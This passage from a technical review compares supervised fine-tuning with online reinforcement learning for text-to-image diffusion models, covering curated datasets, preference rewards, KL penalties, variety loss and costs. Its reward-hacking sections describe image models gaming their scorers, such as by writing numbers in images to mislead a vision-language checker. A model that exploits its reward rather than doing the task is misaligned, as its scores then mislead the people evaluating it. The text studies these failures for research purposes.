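Later teams also kept their fine-tuning sets small. *DiT-Air* (2025) describes fine-tuning on 1,033 image-caption pairs, which its developers picked by hand after two aesthetic models filtered the pre-training data. Meta never released its 2,000 images, but Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues published a set of 3,350 images in *Alchemist* (2025) and tested it on five public models.

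Startsev and colleagues used a pre-trained diffusion model to replace most of the human work in selecting images. They gave the model a long prompt with words such as "artistic" and "complex" and measured how strongly its internal connections between words and image regions responded to each candidate image. They used a hand-scored sample of 1,000 images to find which responses best separated good images from poor ones, so the selection still depended on human taste. They then scored each candidate by the sum of those responses and kept the top 3,350 of about 300 million images.

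Three expert annotators compared each fine-tuned model with its original on 500 prompts. The table gives the fine-tuned model's win rate on each criterion:

| Model | Beauty | Complexity | Freedom from defects | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 78% | 47% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 69% | 81% | 56% | 57% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 61% | 78% | 51% | 52% |
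| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 57% | 67% | 50% | 51% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 62% | 72% | 41% | 49% |

Fine-tuning on *Alchemist* made the images more attractive and much more detailed, but hardly any more faithful to the prompt. The largest model also made more visible errors, which Startsev and colleagues attribute partly to the extra detail, since it leaves more room for mistakes. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on an equally large set of 3,350 images with high LAION aesthetic scores. Annotators found the *Alchemist* versions more beautiful in 56% to 60% of comparisons, so how the images were chosen mattered.

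Startsev and colleagues also relaxed their threshold to get sets of about 7,000 and 19,000 images. For all five models, fine-tuning on the small set won 60% to 75% of beauty comparisons against fine-tuning on the largest. Dai and colleagues found that more images helped, but they drew their subsets at random from one pool of equal quality, while the larger *Alchemist* sets included lower-scoring images. Together, the two tests suggest that adding images helps a little if they are equally good, and that lowering the standard to add more does harm.

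Fine-tuning on a very large set of images can also improve aesthetic quality. In *Fine-T2I*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one with over six million, nearly all generated by Z-Image and FLUX.2, plus 168,000 real photographs. They used an aesthetic predictor to choose among candidates and a vision-language model to reject images with defects or a poor match to the prompt. They then fine-tuned LlamaGen, an older autoregressive model, for about one pass over the data. Human raters preferred the look of the tuned model's images to the untuned version's in 80.7% of comparisons, and their match to the prompt in 65.3%.

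Ma and colleagues did not test smaller samples of their set, so a few thousand of these images might have done nearly as well. The newer generators were also stronger teachers for LlamaGen.

### Styles that no reward describes

SFT has another advantage when the goal is a particular look, such as one illustrator's style or a magazine's house style. A developer may find the look hard to describe, but SFT can teach it from examples without a description. The denoising loss makes images like the examples more likely, including in features that nobody had thought to name.

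A reward needs a scorer that can recognise the style, and general preference models are poor at this. In one example from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the base model kept the storybook style of the Swedish illustrator Elsa Beskow when the prompt asked for it, but drifted towards photorealism after RL with a general preference score in the reward. A developer could train a classifier to recognise the style and use its output as the reward, but that would need the same example pictures and some counterexamples.

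Startsev and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on anime or classical art gives strong results in those styles but usually weakens the model elsewhere. This makes such training sets unsuitable for a public image generator, though they may suit a studio with one house style.

### Raising an aesthetic score with online RL

RL removes the need to find perfect pictures, because a reward model can score whatever the image model makes. DDPO showed this in 2023 by training directly on the LAION aesthetic score, with no example images. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues instead trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with a KL penalty, raising its score on test prompts from 21.72 to 23.31.

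They also measured the images with scorers that had no part in the training. These averages come from DrawBench prompts, and DeQA is a model that rates visible distortions:

| Reward in training | LAION aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval checker, with KL penalty | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| PickScore, with KL penalty | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |
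| PickScore, without KL penalty | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |

The aesthetic score rose when PickScore was the reward but fell slightly when the model was trained on counts and positions, so the gain comes from the reward rather than from RL itself. All three outside scores rose with PickScore as the reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PickScore probably overlaps with these measures, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be. The highest aesthetic score in the table belongs to a model whose images had collapsed into one style, a problem that can't be detected by averaging the scores of single images.

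GRPO also magnifies small differences in aesthetic score, because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Four images with PickScores of 21.70, 21.71, 21.72 and 21.73 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as images with scores of 20, 21, 22 and 23. If the images are equally good and the scores differ only because the scorer is slightly noisy, the update is just as large but its direction is random.

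Pref-GRPO, a variant from 2025, has a judge compare a group's images in pairs and rewards each image with the share of comparisons it wins. Rewards then no longer depend on tiny score differences. But if the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are always 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, however close they are. The method therefore helps only if the judge can rank images of similar quality more accurately than scores can.

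Newer reward models use more varied training data. HPSv3, from 2025, was trained on real photographs as well as generated images, while most earlier preference models used only generated ones. Ma and colleagues still found both HPSv2 and HPSv3 too lenient for choosing fine-tuning images, because the scores often did not reflect small mismatches and common defects.

Ban and colleagues had far more votes to learn from. Most of them work for the company behind Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see images from two unnamed models and vote for one. They trained a reward model on about five million of these votes and then used DiffusionNFT to train FLUX.2-dev, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In some runs, they added a faithfulness reward, for which a vision-language model checks whether everything in the prompt is present. A constraint reward discouraged unrequested additions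 when the prompt called for strict adherence. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as judge, preferred the trained model to the base model:

| Reward | With the Arena preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraint | 64.2% | 58.1% |

When preference was the only reward, the training score kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. Using faithfulness alone also did badly, with a win rate of 36.6%. With the full three-part reward, the win rate rose with the number of votes used to train the preference model, from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with all of them. These percentages are all somewhat too high, because Ban and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint with the same judge and prompts they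 used to measure the win rates.

### Do people like the higher-scoring images more?

Arena's users supplied a better test. Ban and colleagues entered their final FLUX.2-dev model, an average of two training runs, in the site's blind votes. Its Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, was 1,202, against 1,133 for the base model. By the usual formula, a lead of 69 points means winning

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-69/400}} \approx 60\%$$

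of direct comparisons. Given the stated margins of error on the two ratings, anything from about 57% to 62% is plausible. The AI judges had put the final model's win rate between 57% and 66%, depending on the judge and the preference model, so they were roughly right. On a second base model, Ideogram 4, the gain was only about 20 points, or 53% of comparisons, with a margin of 13 points on the trained model's rating alone.

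People preferred the results of online RL, at least when the reward combined preference with other signals. However, the reward model had learned from votes on Arena, the same website used for the test, so the result shows that training can satisfy Arena's voters but is weaker evidence about other people's preferences. Arena votes also combine judgments of beauty and prompt accuracy.

The attractiveness of a face can also bias votes. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and rate how attractive they found each one. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, where image quality should hardly differ, they tended to rank the more attractive face higher. They did so even when asked to judge only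 image quality, though the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

Preference models also tend to give attractive faces higher scores. Mannering and colleagues edited faces along 40 attributes, such as hair colour or age, and checked which edits went with higher scores. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of the five preference models, including PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). It ranked fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30, possibly because that model's annotation instructions put the least weight on personal taste. The LAION predictor, which learned from ratings of single images, did not show the pattern.

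The effect is smaller in ordinary use. Across the outputs of five image models, with the real prompts supplied, the correlation between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Optimization can make the effect much larger. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise to raise a reward, to increase the HPSv2.1 score for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With the image model PixArt-α, the score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, while the face's predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images that match the prompt, but its score rose as the images moved towards the opposite of what the prompt asked for.

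Fine-tuning with reward gradients had a similar effect. Over three passes of training with PickScore or HPSv2.1, generated faces became more attractive on average, younger, and more often female. Mannering and colleagues did not test a policy gradient method, but it would optimize the same scores.

A preference for attractive faces is a mistake when a score is meant to measure image quality or when the user asked for an ordinary face, but not when the aim is simply to please. Much of the bias can be removed afterwards. Subtracting a multiple of the predicted attractiveness from HPSv3's score cut the correlation between the two from 0.33 to 0.09 on Stable Diffusion 3.5's images. This correction requires that someone has already found the bias and can measure it. Mannering and colleagues also cite *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues,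 2025), which makes the broader complaint that preference models give low scores to abstract art and to faces with negative expressions, even when a user wants them.

### One score for many tastes

Even a perfect model of average preference would leave many users dissatisfied. Suppose that for some prompt, 60% of people always prefer a painterly image A and 40% always prefer a plain photograph B. Minimizing the standard loss for preference models then gives a score difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if each person picked A 60% of the time, so the score does not distinguish firm disagreement between users from a weak preference they all share.

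RL can turn this small difference into a large one. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible model multiplies the base model's odds of A over B by $\exp(0.41/\beta)$. If the base model draws each half the time and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model draws A 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer A. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it draws A 98% of the time, so people who prefer B almost never get it.

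Curated fine-tuning has a similar problem, since the specialists' taste replaces the majority's. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that beauty varies from person to person and that their selection depends on culture. They therefore used five annotators per comparison, but a majority vote among five people still yields one verdict. SFT makes it easy to train a separate model for each taste, if 100 good examples are enough for each. With RL, a separate reward model for each taste would probably need thousands of votes, judging by Ban and colleagues' results.

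### Where human raters have compared SFT with RL

In a few experiments, human raters compared SFT and online RL directly and preferred RL. In Fan and colleagues' study, raters preferred the image quality of online RL, and SFT sometimes lowered the aesthetic score. In Zhang and colleagues' larger study, raters ranked the policy gradient above reward-weighted SFT. Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with SFT on PickScore, but without human raters.

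In all three, SFT imitated images the model itself had generated. This is a weak form of SFT for this purpose because it leaves out pictures from other sources selected for their quality. Dai et al., Startsev et al. and Ma et al. used such pictures, chosen by hand or by automatic filters, and had people judge the results, but none reported a comparison with an RL-trained version of the same model. Ban et al. reported human votes on RL but had no SFT model.

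The win rates from these separate studies don't show whether SFT or RL improves aesthetic quality more, because the baselines differed. Dai and colleagues' 83% was against a model with no earlier fine-tuning, while the 60% implied by Arena's votes was against a polished public release. Startsev and colleagues found smaller gains in beauty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium than on the oldest models, and they suspect that the newer models had already had some fine-tuning. A fair test would train two copies of the same base model, one with SFT on a few thousand chosen images and the other with RL on a preference reward, then ask people who had no part in choosing the images or the reward which results they prefer.

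## Reward hacking, loss of quality and loss of variety

Fine-tuning can raise a model's reward while making its images uglier or more alike. SFT on a model's own images tends to amplify the flaws in those images, whereas online RL can drift towards images that the base model almost never made and that the scorer happens to rate highly. The usual protection is a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, but this penalty behaves quite differently in SFT and online RL.

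### Over-saturated images from supervised fine-tuning

Lee et al. and Fan et al. both found that SFT on the model's own samples often made colours too strong. Fan et al. think the likely cause is the fixed dataset, which came from the base model. The denoising loss also trains the model to copy features that the reward does not measure, such as garish colours in an otherwise correct picture.

Classifier-free guidance may add to the problem, because it exaggerates the effect of the prompt during sampling. A network trained on guided images learns some of this exaggeration, and the sampler then applies guidance again. Black and colleagues found that guidance damaged repeated filtering in a similar way, but neither team tested whether it causes over-saturation.

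### Images that exploit the scorer

Online RL can produce stranger failures. Black and colleagues used DDPO to train a model on prompts that asked for a specific number of animals. The reward again depended on how closely a description of the image by the vision-language model LLaVA matched the prompt. The image model learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One example shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Even this rough lettering misled LLaVA. Researchers call the use of text in an image to mislead a model a typographic attack.

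If a few images in a batch contain a written number and score above average, the policy gradient update makes such images more likely, just as it would for images that match the prompt. Later batches then contain more images with written numbers.

In another run, Black and colleagues rewarded large JPEG files, and the images eventually turned into noise with no recognisable content. The scorer measured file size correctly, since noise compresses badly, but the reward left out everything else that people want from an image.

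He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a definition of reward hacking that covers both cases. A stand-in reward $\tilde R$ is hackable if some model that maximises it does worse on the true reward $R$ than the base model did:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad\text{for some}\quad \pi \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

Here $J$ is the average reward of a model's images. Nobody can compute the true reward, so researchers check whether scores not used in training fall. When He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text in images without a KL penalty, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and the preference score HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 8.11. The images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

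A reward model's errors also depend on the skill. Fan and colleagues compared ImageReward with human labels on pairs of images:

| Prompts about | ImageReward agrees with people | CLIP agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 86% | 82% |
| Location | 80% | 81% |
| Combinations of objects | 80% | 71% |
| Count | 74% | 66% |
| Complex requests from real users | 65% | 55% |

Among the simple skills, ImageReward was least reliable on counts. The wolves prompt was also the one where Black and colleagues saw an early drop in the aesthetic score, but one prompt is too little evidence to establish a connection.

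### The KL penalty in online training

DPOK penalises the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model. This is the average, over images from the trained model, of the logarithm of how much more likely each image has become. Diffusion models cannot easily compute the probability of a finished image, so Fan and colleagues use an upper bound that adds up the divergence at each denoising step:

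$$\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_0|c)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_t|c)}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

The bound follows from comparing whole sampling paths. Two models can take different paths to the same image, so their paths differ at least as much as their finished images do. Taking logarithms then gives a sum over steps with no term for the starting noise, as in the policy gradient.

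The exact gradient of this sum has two parts. The first pulls the network's predictions back towards the base model's at the points the sampler visits. The second counts later divergence as a negative reward for earlier steps. Fan and colleagues drop the second part to save computation and report that the first works well on its own.

In Flow-GRPO, each step of both models is a Gaussian with the same spread, so Liu and colleagues can write the penalty for one step exactly:

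$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\Delta t}{2\sigma_t^2}\left(1+\frac{(1-t)\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\right)^2\|v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the step size, and $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the velocities that the trained and base models predict. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, the factor in front of the velocity difference is proportional to $(1-t)/t$. The same change in velocity adds 81 times as much to the penalty at $t=0.1$, near the end of sampling, as at $t=0.9$, near the start. The penalty therefore restrains changes in fine detail much more than changes in layout.

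A KL penalty discourages reward hacking but does not rule it out. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal model generates each image with probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(\tilde R(x)/\beta)$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's distribution and $\tilde R$ is the scorer's reward. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the scorer gives a fake success one point more than an honest image. Training to this optimum multiplies the odds of the fake by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A trick that appears in one in a million of the base model's images then rises to only about 2% of images, but one that appears in one in a thousand rises to about 96%.

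### The KL penalty on a fixed set of images

SFT has no images from the trained model on which to compute the online penalty. Fan and colleagues therefore reverse the divergence and average over the base model's images, which they have already stored. Minimising $\text{KL}(p_{\text{pre}}\|p_\theta)$ is the same as making all the base model's images likelier with equal weight. They tried two versions of this penalty, both with strength $\gamma$. Leaving out a factor for the noise level, the losses for one image are

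$$\text{KL-D:}\quad (r+\gamma)\,\|x_0 - f_\theta\|^2$$

$$\text{KL-O:}\quad r\,\|x_0 - f_\theta\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f_{\text{pre}} - f_\theta\|^2$$

where $r$ is the image's reward, $f_\theta$ is the clean image that the network predicts from the noisy one, and $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the base model's prediction. KL-D adds a constant to every weight, so the model imitates all the stored images more evenly, including bad ones. KL-O penalises distance from the base model's prediction. That prediction averages over many possible clean images, so it does not carry the flaws of one particular sample.

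A calculation shows why fixed and fresh images lead to different behaviour. Suppose 10% of a fine-tuned model's images are garish pictures of a kind that the base model produced once in a million images, and nothing else has changed. The online divergence is about 1.06, and the offline one only about 0.11. If the base model had produced such pictures once in a billion images, the online divergence would rise to 1.75, while the offline one would stay the same. The stored images include almost none of the garish ones, so the offline penalty reflects only the slight drop in the frequency of ordinary images.

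The opposite happens when a model loses variety. If it stops drawing half of what the base model drew and draws the other half twice as often, the online divergence is only $\log 2$, or 0.69, but the offline divergence is infinite because some stored images have zero probability. In principle, the online penalty is better at preventing strange new images, while the offline penalty is better at preventing a loss of variety.

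Fan and colleagues tested the penalties on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", scoring 50 images from each model. Online RL sometimes produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes without a penalty, but achieved high ImageReward and aesthetic scores with one. For SFT, they tried $\gamma$ values of 0.1, 1, 2 and 5. KL-D raised the aesthetic score slightly, but even the largest value did not improve the look of the images much. KL-O reduced over-saturation more noticeably, but ImageReward was much lower when $\gamma$ was large.

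The direction of these results fits the calculation, since over-saturation barely shows up when measured on stored images. But the results come from one prompt, and SFT and RL differed in their updates as well as their penalties.

### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues ran a larger test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The quality scores again come from DrawBench prompts, and higher is better on all of them:

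| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | LAION aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval checker | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval checker | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |

On GenEval, the penalty prevented almost all the loss of quality without lowering the final score. Object detectors and text readers do not measure beauty, so without the penalty, nothing stopped the images from deteriorating.

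Training with PickScore as the reward and without the penalty did not lower the quality scores, but different seeds gave nearly the same picture. The penalty prevented this loss of variety.

Black and colleagues cited research on language models suggesting that a KL penalty may do no more than stopping training early. They used no penalty and chose by eye the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate. In Flow-GRPO, however, the GenEval runs with and without a penalty had the same final score but very different image quality. Stopping the unpenalised run earlier might have saved some quality, but its score would have been lower.

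The penalty slows training. He and colleagues trained models to draw between one and nine objects. After 2,000 steps, accuracy had risen from 0.28 to 0.77 without a penalty, 0.56 with $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.41 with $\beta = 0.04$. Liu and colleagues report that reward hacking still occurs on some prompts with the penalty in place.

Zhang and Liu examined the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint that Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval prompts without the penalty. It scored 0.92 overall by Zhang and Liu's strict rule, against 0.91 with the penalty, but its images were very different. They all had the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly identical compositions. The model now passed the detector's check for "a purple bear" on every seed by drawing an animal instead of a toy, and for "a brown orange" 97% of the time by drawing a dried slice.

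Training lowered the success rate on some prompts. The rate for "a white sandwich" was 0.28 in the base model, 0.84 after training with the penalty and 0.03 after training without it. Ten prompts lost more than 0.1 without the penalty, compared with one prompt with it. The average score does not show these losses or the uniform backgrounds.

### Why images become more alike

Variety falls even with the penalty. Zhang and Liu generated eight images for each of 200 prompts, used the DINOv2 network to turn them into numerical summaries, and measured the average distance between the summaries. The distance fell from 0.36 in the base model to 0.24 in the standard Flow-GRPO checkpoint. It fell on every skill, and most on position prompts, from 0.39 to 0.22.

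Part of this fall is harmless. A model can get a prompt wrong in many ways, so removing the failures makes the remaining images more alike. If a prompt says which side of the tie the dog should be on, the user wants it on that side in every image. But Zhang and Liu found that the correct images for position prompts tended to share one stereotyped layout, which the prompts did not require.

They attribute the loss of variety to the same process that improves a skill. The network's prediction changes smoothly with the noise, so an update that favours one successful sampling path also shifts nearby paths towards the same image. As a result, more seeds produce a correct image, but fewer of the images are distinct.

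The reward adds a pressure of its own, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe mathematically. They divide the images for a prompt into kinds, such as different camera angles or styles. If kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, maximising the reward changes its share according to

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\left(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\right)$$

Every kind of image with an above-average reward grows at the expense of the others. For any two kinds, the logarithm of the ratio of their shares changes at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, so even a tiny difference eventually eliminates the kind with the lower reward. If a scorer gives slightly higher rewards to elephants seen from the front, elephants seen from the side will eventually disappear, even though users didn't ask for a front view. The equation leaves out the KL penalty,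 which would stop the process while a mixture of kinds remained.

### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO is based on the observation that most high-scoring images deserve their scores, so penalizing all of them slows learning for little benefit. It penalizes only about 10% of each batch, choosing images whose training reward looks too high compared with their scores from ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor.

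The method computes the share of the batch that an image beats on each scorer. The image's suspicion score is its share on the training reward minus its average share on the two other scorers. Suppose the training reward is text accuracy, and a noisy picture with perfect lettering beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, 10% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward. Its suspicion score is $0.95 - 0.15 = 0.80$. A good picture with the same lettering that beats 60% of the batch on both other scorers gets 0.35, so it is less likely to be penalized.

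The method also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the two differ enough, or after a set number of steps. The penalty then limits sudden changes without making the model keep the base model's weaknesses.

To protect variety, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. If two good images each have an advantage of 0.9 and their distances are 0.3 and 0.05, their new advantages are 0.27 and 0.045. Negative advantages stay the same, so being unusual doesn't improve a bad image's advantage.

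He and colleagues report these results after 2,000 steps of training on the GenEval reward. The runs marked with an asterisk did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation:

| Method | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty* | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
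| GRPO, KL penalty on every image* | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety factor | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as unpenalised training and kept most of the image quality, though its HPSv3 score ended slightly below the base model's. The ordinary penalty preserved quality better but had reached a GenEval score of only 0.81 by the same point in training. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences in reward, but removing this step helped only a little.

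Variety ended above the base model's level, but this result needs some caution because the evaluation uses distances between image summaries, and training had rewarded those same distances. PickScore and HPSv3 are fairer checks than ImageReward or the aesthetic score, which were used in setting the penalties.

Resetting the reference also removes any limit on the model's total distance from the base model. In the text-writing task, accuracy rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60. This slow decline suggests that GARDO delays reward hacking more than it prevents it.

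### Rewarding rare kinds of image

*DiverseGRPO* adds a diversity bonus to the reward. It clusters a prompt's images by visual similarity and gives each image a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n_k$ is the size of the image's cluster. If 21 of 24 elephants face the camera and three stand side-on, the square root is 1.07 for the common view and 2.83 for the rare one. Because the bonus is added, a poor image also earns it if it is rare. GARDO multiplies positive advantages instead of adding a bonus, partly to avoid this problem.

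DiverseGRPO's other change is to the KL penalty. Images that share their early sampling steps turn out much more alike, and the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the change in variety. The usual penalty is weakest in those steps. DiverseGRPO removes the division by the noise variance, so under Flow-GRPO's schedule a given change in velocity would get the same penalty at every step. It applies this new penalty to the first four steps and no penalty to the rest.

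The table compares variety by DreamSim, a measure designed to match human judgements of visual similarity:

| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO | DiverseGRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 19% |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 14% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 14% |

The quality scores were equal or slightly higher in all three cases, so the extra variety did not come from weaker training. The Flow-GRPO runs had no KL penalty, because it slowed them too much for a direct comparison, so the results do not establish an advantage over Flow-GRPO with the penalty, as its developers recommend. The choice of reward may affect variety as much as the remedy does, since plain Flow-GRPO with HPSv3 kept more variety than DiverseGRPO with PickScore.

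The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes DisCo, which penalises similar faces within one picture of several people, and DivGenBench, a benchmark that measures how far preference training narrows a model's output. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) is named after a distribution with all its probability at a single point, the end state of unrestrained reward maximisation. The paper compares methods by their variety at equal reward and by their reward at equal variety. Holding one of the two equal matters because a method can keep more variety simply by learning less.

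### Does supervised fine-tuning keep more variety?

There is little direct evidence on how SFT and RL compare at equal reward. Liu and colleagues compare SFT, reward-weighted regression, DPO and Flow-GRPO, but report only the reward.

In theory, supervised fine-tuning and online RL can reach the same reward with the same variety. If a network fitted its training images perfectly, reward-weighted regression with exponential weights would give the same distribution of images as ideal online RL with a matching KL penalty.

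Without a penalty, RL could reduce variety much more than filtering does. Suppose a base model draws four wolves correctly a third of the time, in many kinds of park. Perfect filtering keeps all those parks in their original proportions, but a model trained with unpenalised RL can get the same reward by drawing one correct picture every time.

In practice, SFT also loses variety. Lee and colleagues saw less varied images for some prompts after a single round, and Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest attributed the poor results of repeated filtering to shrinking variety. Neither finding includes a measurement comparable to the fall from 0.36 to 0.24 under Flow-GRPO. SFT also usually reaches a lower reward than RL, so a fair comparison would need an earlier RL checkpoint with the same reward as the SFT model.

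## Costs, and how current image models combine the two

Whether SFT or online RL costs more depends on whether a developer already has the good images SFT needs or the good scorer online RL needs. Companies that release image models usually use both, starting with SFT.

### Computing time

Counting runs of the image network is one way to compare how much computation SFT and Flow-GRPO need. Training on one noisy image takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs, because calculating the gradient takes roughly twice as much as making the prediction. SFT therefore needs the equivalent of about three runs each time it trains on an existing picture. Flow-GRPO needs the equivalent of about 40 runs per image, 10 for the sampling steps and 30 to train on them, and guidance and the KL penalty add more.

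By this count, Emu's fine-tuning took at most 2.9 million runs, for 15,000 updates on batches of 64. Flow-GRPO would reach the same number after generating 72,000 images, or 3,000 groups of 24. The comparison ignores differences in network size and resolution, so it is only a rough guide to GPU time.

SFT takes less computation mainly because it can reuse existing images, so it loses much of this advantage when the model has to generate its own examples. In the comparison of update rules by Liu and colleagues, SFT generated 24 images for each one it trained on, which saved computation on the update but not on generation. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, SFT and online RL needed the same number of generated images and calls to the reward model.

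Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on 24 A800 GPUs at 512 by 512 pixels. They show GPU hours only as training curves, but Xue and colleagues later gave a figure of 956 GPU hours for training with PickScore, which would take about 40 hours on 24 GPUs. Newer algorithms such as AWM need far fewer GPU hours.

Even a large RL stage uses much less compute than pre-training. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes an image model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 192,000 A100 GPU hours to train before RL. The RL stage ran on 64 A100s for 180 steps, each with 48 prompts and 24 images per prompt, or 207,360 images in total. The finished model takes 3.15 seconds per image on a faster H100 GPU, so generating that many would take about 180 H100 hours. Updating the model takes additional compute, but the whole RL stage probably used only a percent or two as much as the earlier training.

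GPT-4.1-mini also scored each of those images against eleven requirements, ten written for the prompt and one about physical plausibility. Large scorers like this can delay training. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes running the reward models on separate servers, which score finished images in the background while the GPUs do other work.

### Human labels

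Annotators had to go through about 200,000 candidates to find the 2,000 images used to fine-tune Emu. In online RL, most of the human work usually goes into training the reward model. This can take hundreds of thousands of comparisons, or five million votes for Ban and colleagues, but others can sometimes reuse the result, as with PickScore, which anyone can download. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoided a general reward model by having a person give feedback during online training.

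| Training run | Images generated for training | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Emu (SFT) | None | About 200,000 candidates viewed, 2,000 kept |
| *Alchemist* (SFT) | None | 1,000 images scored |
| DPOK, one prompt (online RL) | 20,000 | 136,892 comparisons, made once for ImageReward |
| *Lens* (online RL) | 207,360 | None for the reward |
| HERO, one prompt (online RL) | 512 to 1,152 | 512 to 1,152 |

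### A person in the loop

HERO fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 for one prompt at a time. In each round the model generates 64 or 128 images, and a person marks the good ones and picks the best. A small network $E$ then learns to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that the good images lie closer to the best one than the bad images do. The reward is the cosine similarity to the best image:

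$$R(x) = \frac{E(x)\cdot E(x_{\text{best}})}{\|E(x)\|\,\|E(x_{\text{best}})\|}$$

This turns yes-or-no labels into a graded score, which DDPO uses to update the model. On one prompt, a reward of 1 for good images and 0 for the rest gave a 78% success rate, compared with 91% for the graded score.

HERO also reuses seeds that produced good images. About half of the next round's images start from noise close to the best image's seed, and the rest start from noise close to the seeds of other good images.

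Hiranaka and colleagues compared HERO with DreamBooth, a form of SFT, which they trained on the four images that the human evaluators liked best:

| Prompt | Judgements for HERO | Success before | DreamBooth | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1 hand" | 1,152 | 11.9% | 28% | 34.2% |
| "photo of one blue rose in a vase" | 512 | 35.4% | 47.9% | 80.7% |
| "a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box" | 512 | 42.2% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
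| "narcissus by a quiet spring and its reflection in the water" | 512 | 40.6% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window" | 512 | 41.2% | 92.2% | 99.5% |

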